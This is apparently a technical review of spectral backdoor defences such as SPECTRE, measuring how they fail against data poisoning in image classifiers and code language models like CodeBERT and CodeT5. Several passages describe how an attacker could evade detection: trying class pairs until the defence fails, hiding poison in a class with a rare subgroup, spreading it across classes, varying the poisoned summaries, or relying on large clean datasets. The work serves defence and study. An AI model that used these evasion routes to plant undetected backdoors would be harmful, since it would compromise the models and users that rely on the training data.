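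The evidence for SPECTRE against such attackers is good. It handled three quite different kinds of trigger and worked at poison levels where the older methods removed almost nothing. A defender worried about published attacks has good reason to prefer it to the top-direction method, but should still test the retrained network where possible, given the results for other pairs of classes.

The evidence is also only experimental, because the theorem on robust estimation does not cover the retrained network. A later paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, uses SPECTRE to filter data from many contributors and proves that the combined defence prevents backdoors in a simplified setting. It describes this analysis as the first theoretical justification of its kind.

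Attacks designed to hide from spectral defences are a harder test, but an attacker might not need such an attack. Under the threat model, the attacker knows enough to train the network, run SPECTRE on it and see whether the poison survives. CIFAR-10 has 90 possible pairs of source and target classes, so an attacker who would accept any wrong answer could try pairs until the defence failed. An attacker who needs a particular mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, has only one pair and would have to vary the trigger instead.

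## What the method assumes about clean data

SPECTRE can also fail against a simple attack if the clean images contain a small group that looks like poison. The guarantee for robust estimation assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution. Real ones don't, but SPECTRE only requires the clean representations of a class to be close enough to Gaussian, within the k directions it keeps, that no small group of them stands out the way poison does.

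### Resilience

In robust statistics, a data set is resilient if deleting any small part of it hardly changes its mean or covariance. Its mean is resilient with parameters ε and τ if deleting any fraction of the points up to ε moves the mean by at most τ. For the covariance, the limit applies to the change in variance in every direction.

Every robust estimator needs the mean and covariance of the clean data to change little when a small fraction of the points is deleted. Suppose deleting some 2% of a class would move its mean by τ. Those points could be genuine or poison, and the estimator gives the same answer either way, so its error must be at least τ/2 in one of the two cases. The same argument applies to the covariance.

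The table compares three kinds of clean data along a single direction. The first follows a bell curve. The second follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. The third is a bell curve plus a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data and lies eight standard deviations from the rest.

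| | Bell curve | Heavy tails | Bell curve with a 2% subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean if the top 2% is deleted, in standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Share of the variance that comes from the most extreme 2% | 14% | 44% | 55% |
| Variance of all the data after whitening with the other 98% | 1.15 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Heavy tails barely affect the mean, but they make the covariance unreliable because variance depends on squared distances. The last row gives the variance SPECTRE would find if its filter deleted the most extreme 2%. With heavy tails it is 1.8 instead of 1, the same increase that a 2% poison group about six standard deviations out would produce. The QUE score would then put most of its weight on that direction, and the defender would delete clean images from the tails.

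This is probably how too large a k makes SPECTRE fail, since the extra directions may include heavy-tailed ones, as Hayase and colleagues warn.

Small classes are less resilient because each image has more effect on the class's statistics. In k whitened dimensions, a typical clean image has a squared length of about k, so in a class of n images it adds about k/n to the variance along its own direction. With k = 60, that is 0.012 in a class of 5,000 and 0.12 in a class of 500. In a class of 50 it is 1.2, which is more than the true variance of 1, so a single clean image could be mistaken for a spectral signature.

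### A natural subgroup that scores like poison

Suppose a class of 5,000 images labelled "deer" contains 4,800 ordinary deer, 100 deer in snow and 100 poisoned trucks. The defender keeps 20 directions of the images' feature space. All three groups have the same spread. The mean of the snow deer is 8 standard deviations from the mean of the ordinary deer in one direction, and the mean of the trucks is 8 standard deviations away in a perpendicular direction.

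The filter has no reason to treat the two small groups differently, so assume that it deletes both. The defender then whitens with the covariance of the ordinary deer. Along the snow direction, the variance of the whole class is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (64 + 1) = 2.28. Along the truck direction it is also 2.28, and in the other 18 directions it is 1. With α = 4, the QUE score gives the snow and truck directions a weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and each of the others a weight of 1. The weights add up to 127.2, so the average score of a snow deer is

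(54.6 × 65 + 54.6 × 1 + 18 × 1) / 127.2 ≈ 28.5.

The same calculation gives 28.5 for the trucks, while ordinary deer average 1. A defender who assumes 100 poisoned images deletes the 150 with the highest scores. Almost all of these come from the two small groups, so on average the defender removes 75 trucks but also loses 75 snow deer, three-quarters of that group. The 25 remaining trucks would probably be harmless with a single-pixel trigger, since even 31 produced a backdoor that worked only 8% of the time.

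If the snow deer lie 10 units out instead of 8, they also keep some of the poison from being removed. The snow direction then has an excess variance of 2, compared with 1.28 for the truck direction, and gets about four times the weight. Snow deer have an average score of 65, and trucks 11. The defender deletes all 100 snow deer but only 50 trucks. That leaves 50 poisoned images, which is in the range where the single-pixel backdoor starts to work. An attacker with access to the training data could look for a target class with such a subgroup.

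The QUE score would separate the trucks from the snow deer if the defender knew the covariance of all 4,900 clean images, snow deer included. Whitening would then remove the excess variance in the snow direction, and with both groups 8 units out, trucks would average about 48 and snow deer 1.3. But the representations would look exactly the same if the two groups swapped places, so no estimator that uses only the representations can identify which group to keep. Someone has to look at the images, and even that may not be enough if the trigger resembles a natural feature.

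### Cats and dogs in one class

Variety within a class does not always weaken detection. Tran and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to increase the variance of the clean images. They added automobile images with a trigger, labelled "pets", using four backdoors at two poison levels. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded 90% to 99.7% of the time. The top-direction method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and after retraining the attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time.

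In eight more runs, poisoned pets were labelled "automobile", and between 0 and 6 poisoned images survived. Those runs are less relevant because the clean images in the target class were ordinary automobiles.

The merger may well have done so little harm because the poison lay much farther from the pets than the cats lay from the dogs. If the cat and dog means are a distance D apart, two equal halves add D²/4 to the variance along the line between them. Poison at a distance Δ from the pets, making up 5% of the data, adds only about Δ²/21. If the other variation is similar along both lines, Δ must be more than about 2.3D for the poison to determine the top direction. A network that learns a single label for both animals no longer has a reason to keep them apart, which may have helped keep D small.

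The experiment doesn't test rare subgroups, which are the greater danger to SPECTRE. If a subgroup makes up a share p of a class, its mean can lie at most √((1 − p)/p) of the whole class's standard deviations from the class mean, because moving the subgroup further out also raises that standard deviation. For half the class the limit is 1, so neither cats nor dogs as a group can look like extreme outliers. For 2% of the class it is 7. The covariance can therefore stay quite resilient when two large groups are merged, but lose that resilience when a few unusual images are added. Tran and colleagues' test is good evidence that detection can work on a mixed class, but only when the class is a mixture of large groups.

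### Classes of unequal size

The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size, which is rare outside benchmarks. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested twelve defences on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was larger than each of the other nine by a fixed ratio. At a ratio of 200, one class has 5,000 images and the other nine have 25 each. The attacker takes images from the small classes, adds a trigger and gives them the label of the large class. Lin and colleagues made sure every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

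The table shows the share of poisoned images that three methods detected when the trigger was a small chessboard pattern.

| Ratio of largest to smallest class | Top direction | Clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 56.1% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 50.8% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 29.7% | 39.2% | 100.0% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 83.3% |

Lin and colleagues' own method, RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation), adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change. Poisoned images tend to change less, because the trigger keeps pushing the prediction towards the target class. RPP judges each image separately, so it doesn't have to estimate a covariance. But it sets its threshold with about 100 images that the defender knows to be clean, which SPECTRE's defender does not have. At a ratio of 200, it flagged 14% of the clean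 images.

SPECTRE was not among the twelve defences. The poison went into the largest class, so the results do not show what happens when the target class is small. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline of the top-direction method to both the imbalance and the low number of poisoned images. The number probably matters a great deal. At a poison rate of 0.3% of the training set, which they use in several tests, there would be 150 poisoned images in the balanced data but only about 16 at an imbalance ratio of 100. That drop alone should weaken the signature.

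The number of poisoned images can't fully explain the drop in detection, though. At that rate, the numbers at ratios of 100 and 200 would be almost equal, yet detection fell from 29.7% to 0.1%. The pattern is less regular with other triggers. With the Trojan trigger, the top-direction method detected 35% of the poison at a ratio of 10, 58% at 100 and 15% at 200.

SPECTRE was designed for weak signatures, so it might be better at detecting a few poisoned images hidden in a large class, but in its own tests it found no poison in several attacks with 15 or 31 poisoned images. If the target class had only 25 images, the defender could not estimate an invertible covariance in more than 24 directions. Lin and colleagues aimed attacks at a small class, but they report those results only for RPP, which still detected 90% of the poison at a ratio of 200.

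### SPECTRE on distilled images

Of the papers that tested unusual clean data, only *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* ran SPECTRE itself. The attacker condenses the training set, a process called distillation, and keeps adjusting the trigger throughout. In the main experiments, the condensed sets held only ten synthetic images per class. The table shows how accurately SPECTRE classified images in the target class as clean or poisoned, for two distillation methods and two networks.

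| Original data | Direct distillation, two networks | Gradient matching, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100%, 100% | 50%, 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60%, 90% | 60%, 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, 50% | 70%, 40% |
| STL10 (photographs of objects) | 20%, 40% | 50%, 50% |

The target class was half clean and half poisoned images, so guessing would give 50%. SPECTRE was perfect on SVHN with one distillation method and mediocre with the other. On STL10 it never did better than guessing.

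The 20% accuracy on STL10 is odd, because reversing every answer would have given 80%. The score seems to have partly separated the two groups but marked the clean images as the outliers. That can easily happen when half the class is poisoned, because neither group is then the majority.

With so few images, a single one can also change the accuracy by several percentage points, and the covariance cannot be estimated reliably in more than a few dimensions. The failures on STL10 and the successes on SVHN are therefore equally weak evidence of how well SPECTRE works on full data sets.

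### Chest radiographs

Tamang ran his tests on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest radiographs labeled "normal" or "pneumonia". He combined spectral signatures with activation clustering by averaging each image's percentile rank on the spectral score with a 1 if clustering flagged the image or a 0 if it didn't. He did not test SPECTRE and left the comparison with robust methods to future work.

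| Poison, as a share of the training set | Radiographs, spectral score alone | Radiographs, combined score | CIFAR-10, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| 10% | 0.894 | 0.996 | 0.545 |

The figures are AUROCs. The training set has 1,214 normal radiographs, which form the target class, and 3,494 that show pneumonia. As on CIFAR-10, converting scores to percentile ranks caps the AUROC. Even a perfect ordering of the target class would reach only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, and the spectral score came within 0.01 of that every time, so it had little room to improve. The combination's apparent clear improvement on the radiographs comes mainly from the clustering flag making up for the AUROC lost in the conversion to ranks.

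In tests without poison, clustering flagged none of the 4,708 radiographs in any of five runs, but it produced false alarms in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs. The 1,731 and 1,499 images it flagged would be 35% and 30% of a single class, which is within the limit on cluster size. K-means may therefore have split one clean class into two natural subgroups.

Chest X-rays resemble one another more than photographs of aeroplanes or birds do, which should make the assumption about clean data easier to satisfy. Comparing the two data sets can't prove this, because they also differ in size and number of classes.

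### The cost of deleting rare images

A hospital may care most about the images that a spectral filter is most likely to delete, such as those of a rare form of a disease. The usual measures of a defence would hardly show the loss. In the first version of the snow example, the defender deletes 75 of 4,900 clean images, a sacrifice rate of only 1.5%. Suppose the test set of 10,000 images contains 20 deer in snow, and the retrained network classifies 10 of them correctly instead of the 18 it would have otherwise. Accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, much less than the variation of about one point in clean accuracy between networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

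A defender would have to measure accuracy on deer in snow separately to see the damage, and would first have to know that these images form a group. Methods that use trusted data have the same problem. Lin and colleagues caution that if their clean calibration images are unrepresentative, false alarms may be more common for some groups, especially under-represented ones.

Deleting an image only when two detectors agree can miss poison and may still remove clean images. Tamang tried a rule that required both a clustering flag and a spectral score in the top 10% of the class. In one run on the radiographs, clustering alone found all the poison with no false alarms, while the joint rule found 61.7% of it. The cut-off is enough to account for the loss, because with 5% of the training set poisoned, the target class has 235 poisoned images out of 1,449, and the top 10% can hold at most 61.7% of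 them. A looser cut-off would catch more. But both detectors flag images that differ from the rest of their class, so they could easily agree on a rare clean subgroup too.

Checking the deletions by eye is more promising. A person has to look at only 150 of the 5,000 images, and can quickly see that a deer in snow belongs in the class and a truck does not. This works less well for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned images do show deer, and a specialist has to check radiographs.

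Collecting more of the rare images from a source the defender trusts would also help. If deer in snow made up 10% of the class instead of 2%, they could lie at most 3 standard deviations from the class mean instead of 7, and the network would have more of them to learn from.

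## What the defender must know: the amount of poison and the class to examine

In practice, a defender has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the guess determines how many images SPECTRE deletes. SPECTRE also compares each image with others of the same class, so the defender needs to know which class contains the poisoned images, or at least have a set of candidate classes.

### Guessing too low or too high

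The table shows how three guesses at the number of poisoned images affect a class with 5,000 clean images. It assumes that the score ranks every poisoned image above every clean one, and that the defender follows the usual rule of deleting 1.5 times the guessed number.

| Assumed number | Images deleted | If there is no poison | If there are 125 poisoned images | If there are 500 poisoned images |
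|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 187 | 187 clean images lost | 62 clean images lost | 313 poisoned images left |
| 250 | 375 | 375 clean images lost | 250 clean images lost | 125 poisoned images left |
| 500 | 750 | 750 clean images lost | 625 clean images lost | 250 clean images lost |

A defender who assumes there are 125 poisoned images when there are 500 will leave at least 313 of them in the training set. In the single-pixel attack on "deer", 250 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 89%, so the retrained network would almost certainly still have the backdoor.

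The factor of 1.5 allows for some error in the defender's guess. Since 31 single-pixel trucks barely produced a working backdoor, a defender with a perfect ranking could leave about that many in the training set. Any guess above 312 would then be enough against 500 trucks, so the defender needs a reasonable upper bound rather than the exact number.

A low guess can also cause trouble before the final deletion, because SPECTRE chooses the class and the number of dimensions by whitening each class with the covariance of the images it would keep. Suppose 500 trucks lie 8 standard deviations north of 5,000 deer, and the defender assumes there are 125 trucks. After 187 deletions, 313 trucks remain and raise the north–south variance of the kept images to 4.5. The variance of the whole class is 6.3, so whitening reduces it to 1.4. A clean class with heavy tails can easily exceed 1.4, since deleting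 the most extreme 2% of images along a heavy-tailed direction already gives a whitened variance of 1.8. The defender could then delete images from the wrong class. With the correct guess, the whitened variance of the deer class would be above 6.

This is a calculation, not an experimental result. Hayase and colleagues did not test how the robust estimator or the search for the class to examine performs when given the wrong poison fraction.

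### Filtering clean data

Qi and colleagues measured how much filtering harms a model when there is no poison, by running several defences on clean CIFAR-10 data and retraining. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Defence | Clean images removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% |
| Top direction | 15.0% | 90.9% |
| SPECTRE | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 92.0% |

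The tenfold difference between the top-direction method and SPECTRE probably comes from the number of classes examined, not the quality of their scores. Qi and colleagues applied the top-direction method to all ten classes, but SPECTRE to only the class with the highest QUE score. If they assumed 500 poisoned images, the rule would delete 750 images from each class examined. Of the 50,000 training images, the top-direction method would then delete 7,500 (exactly 15%) and SPECTRE 750 (exactly 1.5%).

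The loss of accuracy was modest. Networks that Qi and colleagues trained on various poisoned data sets without a defence scored between 91.5% and 92.1%. SPECTRE's 91.6% is within that range, and the top-direction method's 90.9% is slightly below it.

Activation clustering deleted nothing because, as in Tamang's tests, it removed only clusters smaller than 35% of their class. But this limit can also leave poison in the data. When the attacker faintly blended another picture into 150 images, activation clustering removed none of them, while SPECTRE removed 96%. A defender who wants to avoid deleting clean data has to accept missing some weak attacks.

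### Choosing the wrong class

Filtering every class discards more clean data as the number of classes grows. Qi and colleagues also tested on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes of very different sizes. If 0.3% of the training set is poisoned, deleting 1.5 times that amount from each class would remove 19% of the data. In the experiments, the top-direction method removed about 18% of the clean images. With 0.5% poison it removed 25%, less than the 32% predicted by the same calculation, probably because the smallest classes do not have enough images to delete.

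SPECTRE avoids this problem by filtering only one class, but if it picks the wrong class, all the poison remains. This may have happened on GTSRB, where SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images in three standard attacks with 0.3% poison. The top-direction method removed 71% to 97% of them, so the target class must have contained a usable signature.

Qi and colleagues do not explain the failure, but SPECTRE may have picked a class with fewer images than it was supposed to remove. The rule called for removing images equal to 0.45% of the training set. Since SPECTRE found no poison, all of these would have been clean, yet it removed only 0.1% of the clean images. In a fourth attack, with 0.5% poison, it removed every poisoned image and 0.3% of the clean ones, as the rule predicts for the correct class.

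A few unusual images affect a small class more than a large one, so a selector that compares the classes' highest scores may tend to pick small classes. If so, tests on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed the problem, because all its classes are the same size.

### Several target classes

The published version of SPECTRE returns one target class, and Hayase and colleagues tested it only on attacks with one target.

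An attacker could instead label 250 trucks "deer" and 250 aeroplanes "bird". SPECTRE would filter only the class with the higher score. Even if it removed all the poison from that class, the retrained network would still have the other backdoor.

The defender could run the search again on the remaining nine classes with the existing representations, without training another network. But the selector has no threshold, so the defender would not know when to stop. Filtering all ten classes would avoid this problem, although it could remove up to 15% of the data if the defender has to allow for 500 poisoned images in any of them.

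An option that needs less computation would be to whiten each class separately, rank all the images in one list and delete 750 in total. Clean images should average a score of about 1 in every class, so scores would be roughly comparable across classes. Classes with heavy tails would still lose more images. Hayase and colleagues did not try this option.

Spreading the poison across classes has a drawback for the attacker too. If 500 images are divided equally among ten classes, each class gets 50, which is barely enough for a single-pixel trigger to start working. But spreading the poison also makes each group harder to find. The distance that Tran and colleagues' lemma requires between the clean and poisoned means rises from 8σ to 25σ, where σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction.

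### Outputs without classes

A model that writes text has no fixed list of labels. If its training examples pair Python functions with summaries, nearly every summary is different, so the defender can't group them by label the way they could group all the images labelled "deer". The simplest solution is to treat the whole training set as one class.

Examining all the classes together weakens the signature in two ways. The poison makes up a smaller fraction of the data, and the clean data vary more because they now include the differences between classes.

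In code, one such difference is function length. Le and colleagues compared poisoned functions that the top-direction method caught with those it missed. With representations from CodeBERT, a language model for code, the missed functions were longer on average at all three poison levels. With representations from CodeT5, another such model, they were shorter. The score apparently depended partly on ordinary properties of the code.

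Grouping the examples by output would restore something like classes, but it works best when the attacker is careless. In these experiments, every poisoned example had the same summary, "This function is load from the disk safely." A defender could find thousands of identical summaries simply by counting duplicates. An attacker could avoid that check by varying the wording.

### Tuning spectral signatures for code

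Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2022), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted spectral signatures to models of code. As Le and colleagues describe it, they took representations from the model's encoder and attention layers, and used ten or more singular vectors instead of one. With k vectors, the natural score is

τᵢ = ⟨hᵢ − μ, v₁⟩² + … + ⟨hᵢ − μ, v_k⟩²

which is the squared distance from the mean within the k leading directions. Later researchers usually took k = 10 and deleted 1.5 times the known amount of poison.

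Le and colleagues tested whether this is a good setting. They combined seven values of k from 1 to 50, two sources of representations (CodeBERT and CodeT5) and two deletion rates (10% and 15% of the data), which makes 28 settings. Testing each setting against nine attacks took 252 experiments and about 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs.

The nine attacks combined three kinds of trigger with three poison levels. A fixed trigger is always the same dead code or variable name. A grammatical trigger varies at random within a set of rules, and an adaptive trigger depends on the code around it. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with the usual setting first and the best setting second.

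| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Le and colleagues report that better settings reduced the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points across the six attacks for which they considered the usual setting suboptimal. In one of the six, the adaptive trigger at 1%, the success rate was zero with either setting. Over all nine attacks, the average reduction is 28 points.

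A real defender also could not get this improvement, because Le and colleagues picked the best setting for each attack after seeing the results. The best k depended on the amount of poison, which the defender does not know. Averaged over all settings and attacks, the attack success rate was 78% after deleting 10% of the data and 67% after deleting 15%. Most settings failed against most of the heavier attacks.

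The Python training set has about 412,000 functions. If Le and colleagues used all of it, 1% poison would be about 4,100 functions, and even the lower deletion rate would discard 41,000. At 5% poison, the best filter against the fixed trigger left 0.17% of the remaining data poisoned. That would be about 600 functions, and the attack still worked 28% of the time.

The share of poison removed predicts poorly how well a defence stops the attack. Across all the experiments, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. Researchers comparing defences can use this second measure to avoid retraining a model for every setting, but a defender cannot compute either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

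In a smaller test, Le and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, with 1% poison. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success rates of the adaptive trigger (from 25% to 12.5%) and the grammatical trigger (from 100% to 50%), but the fixed trigger still worked every time. These results are weak evidence for a higher k, because the two settings left almost the same proportion of poison in the data. The test may also have used very few triggered examples, since all the success rates are multiples of one-eighth.

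### Estimating the amount of poison

Le and colleagues suggest a way to tell heavy poisoning from light. If the attacker has poisoned a public data set, the test examples may contain as much poison as the training examples. A backdoored model reproduces the attacker's sentence perfectly on the poisoned test examples, so its test score is suspiciously high compared with published results.

They measured summaries by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a text matches a reference. The clean model scored 17.69. Suppose the backdoored model scores 100 on the poisoned share ε of the test set and 17.69 on the rest. Its overall score B would then be 17.69(1 − ε) + 100ε, which gives

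ε = (B − 17.69) / 82.31.

The next table applies this formula to the published scores for two of the triggers.

| True poison fraction | Score, fixed trigger | Estimate | Score, grammatical trigger | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.08 | 10.2% | 26.40 | 10.6% |
| 5% | 21.64 | 4.8% | 21.11 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 19.50 | 2.2% | 17.40 | below zero |

The estimates are good at 5% and 10% poison but useless at 1%, where ordinary differences between training runs have a larger effect than the poison. The method also fails if the attacker leaves the test set clean. In that case, the backdoored models scored between 16.5 and 18.7, and the scores did not rise steadily with the amount of poison.

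### Watermarks as a test of detection

Some developers put backdoors into their own models as watermarks. If a stolen model responds to the secret trigger, the owner can show where it came from. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark called CodeGuard. It replaces single letters in variable names or words with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".

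Li and colleagues trained CodeT5 to summarise Python functions and to write Java code, with watermarks in 5%, 10% or 15% of the examples. When they used spectral signatures to look for the marked examples, the detection rate was below 30% in every setting, both for their own watermark and for two older ones.

That rate is the number of marked examples found divided by the number the filter selects, so random selection would score about the same as the share of marked examples in the data. The results for summaries on one of the two data sets follow.

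| Watermark | 5% of examples marked | 15% of examples marked |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5% | 15% |
| CodeGuard | 4.4–6.6% | 15.4–16.7% |
| CodeMark | 5.8–7.7% | 16.1–18.4% |
| CoProtector | 7.2–8.5% | 18.1–20.2% |

Spectral signatures did hardly better than chance against CodeGuard, and only slightly better against the others. Li and colleagues stood to benefit from this result, since they were promoting a watermark that is hard to detect. But CoProtector's trigger is the fixed word "protection", which should be among the easiest triggers to find.

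They attribute the low rates to weak triggers that barely change the distribution of the data. The model still learned them, since CodeGuard's own watermark worked in at least 94% of tests. A model can learn a trigger reliably without moving the marked examples far along the leading directions of a large and varied training set. SPECTRE's whitening might help, but neither Li and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested it.

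### When the poison fraction shrinks

In the image experiments by Hayase and colleagues, attack and detection failed at about the same number of poisoned images. With 15, SPECTRE found none of them, but no attack worked on more than 2% of triggered images.

Larger training sets may remove this protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that an attack needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data the model sees. If that holds, the poison fraction falls towards zero as the clean data grows, while the attack keeps working. The effect on spectral detection is inferred from the formulas, because none of the experiments above held the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the clean data.

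The next table assumes 250 poisoned examples and increasing amounts of clean data. The clean data are bell-shaped with variance 1 in each of 100 directions, the defender whitens with the true clean covariance, and the poison lies 8 standard deviations out. The second column gives the distance the lemma requires. The last column gives the share of the poison that the defender removes by deleting the 375 examples with the greatest squared length.

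| Clean examples | Distance required by the lemma | Extra variance from the poison | Largest extra variance by chance | Poison deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11σ | 2.9 | 0.30 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 35σ | 0.32 | 0.09 | 84% |
| 500,000 | 110σ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 67% |
| 5,000,000 | 346σ | 0.003 | 0.009 | 47% |

The poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε) × 8², which falls in inverse proportion to the size of the data set. Chance variation falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the size, so it eventually hides the signature. With five million clean examples, the defender can learn nothing about the poison from the top direction.

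Squared length holds up better because it does not depend on finding the right direction. Each poisoned example is 8 standard deviations from the centre, however many clean examples there are. But a larger data set contains more clean examples that are just as unusual, and they take up more of the 375 deletions. In the last row, 133 poisoned examples would remain.

Real data would probably be worse than this, because the variance from natural subgroups does not shrink as the data set grows, while chance variation does. A subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the data and lies 8 standard deviations out adds a variance of 0.064, however large the data set is. In a set of 500,000, that is already twice as much as the poison adds.

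Le and colleagues succeeded with many singular vectors at 1% poison. Their result does not contradict the point above, because they reduced the number of poisoned examples while keeping the total about the same, and they deleted at least ten times as many examples as were poisoned.

Spectral methods should therefore be more useful for fine-tuning, where developers adapt a trained model with a much smaller data set. With 250 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the poison in the calculation above would add a variance of 1.5, about seven times as much as chance. Training twice would also take much less compute on 10,000 examples than on a full pretraining set.

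## The assumption that training separates poisoned from clean examples

Even when a defender knows how much poison to expect and which class to search, spectral methods work only if the network learns in the trial run to represent the poisoned and clean images of a class differently. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption, where "latent" refers to the network's hidden layers. In their definition, the poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate clusters, while the images in any other class form only one.

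### Why training might separate them

One explanation, which goes back to Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the image. The network's last layer takes a feature vector h, gives each class c a score w_c·h + b_c, and picks the class with the highest score. A truck with one altered pixel still looks like a truck, so its "truck" score would normally be higher than its "deer" score. For the network to fit the false "deer" label, that one pixel has to change h enough to make the "deer" score higher. The network therefore learns a very strong response to the trigger, and only the poisoned images produce this response.

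The other explanation is that the network learns to associate the pixel with "deer" as a shortcut, without using anything it has learned about deer. In effect, it learns two unrelated tasks that share a label, and training doesn't require it to represent their images similarly. This explanation also applies to clean-label attacks, where the trigger has less conflicting evidence to outweigh because the picture does show a deer.

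Both explanations are plausible, but neither guarantees separation. With ten classes, the prediction depends only on the nine differences between the class scores, so a representation with 64 entries has at least 55 perpendicular directions in which poisoned and clean images could differ or coincide without affecting the label. An ordinary attack can also fail to produce a usable separation. When Hayase and colleagues labelled 125 images of deer "car", SPECTRE found none of them.

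### Clusters, boundaries and detectable signals

"Separable" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

The most intuitive evidence of separation is a plot with two visible clusters. Qi and colleagues used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together, and found two groups for every standard attack they tested. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a real separation, as a plot of the top two principal directions did for the two-pixel attack on "deer".

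A researcher who knows which images are poisoned can instead look for a flat boundary between the two groups, for example with a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin. In high dimensions, such a boundary can exist by chance. With 4,096 entries per representation, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate 250 randomly chosen images from 5,000 others. With 64 entries it usually can't, but fitting still exaggerates the difference between the groups. If 150 images were chosen at random from a bell-shaped class of about 5,000, the direction that best separates them would still put their mean about two-thirds of a standard deviation from the mean of the others.

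The defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so the separating direction has to be identifiable without that information. Suppose that 150 poisoned images lie 2 standard deviations from 5,000 clean ones, in a whitened space of 64 dimensions. Someone who knew the direction could classify 84% of each group correctly by cutting halfway between the means. But the poison adds only 0.11 to the variance in that direction, while chance alone would raise the largest variance of the clean images by about 0.24, so SPECTRE couldn't reliably identify the right direction from the variance.

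### What the silhouette score measures

Qi and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the class is the average over its images. Although the paper gives the range as 0 to 1, the formula allows values down to −1, for images that lie closer to the other group than to their own.

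The calculation needs the true labels, so a defender can't use it to find poison. The score also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Two round clouds whose means lie 8 standard deviations apart score about 0.78 in two dimensions, 0.18 in 64 and 0.004 in 4,096, because variation in the other directions makes all the distances similar. The clouds hardly overlap in any of these cases, so a low score doesn't prove that detection is impossible. Scores from different networks are also hard to compare.

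### Testing the assumption

Attackers who control only part of the training data can design poison that weakens the separation. Qi and colleagues tested two such attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, alongside six standard ones. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Removed by top direction | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
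|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (a faint second picture) | 89.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| BadNet (a small patch) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| ISSBA (an invisible pattern, different for each image) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Dynamic (a trigger that depends on the image) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
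| TaCT (works only on some source classes) | 96.5% | 62.9% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

The first six rows are good independent evidence for SPECTRE, and the repeat runs make luck a less likely explanation than in the original tests. The results slightly favour the defences, though, because Qi and colleagues trained with and without random image changes, such as flips, and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

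SPECTRE made almost no difference against the last two attacks. The triggers can't explain this, because SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison when Qi and colleagues used the triggers of Adap-Patch in an ordinary attack. The small amount of poison can't explain it either, because SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison in a Blend attack with only 50 poisoned images. SPECTRE also failed against the two adaptive attacks on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where it removed none of their poison but all the poison in two standard attacks.

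SPECTRE may have missed the Adap-Patch poison because it searched the wrong class, which would be a simpler explanation than overlapping representations. The usual rule deletes 225 images when 150 are poisoned. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class would have removed about 4.4% of the poison, or some 20 images over three runs, but SPECTRE removed none. Either the poisoned images were closer to the centre than typical clean ones, or SPECTRE searched the wrong class, as it may have done on the traffic signs.

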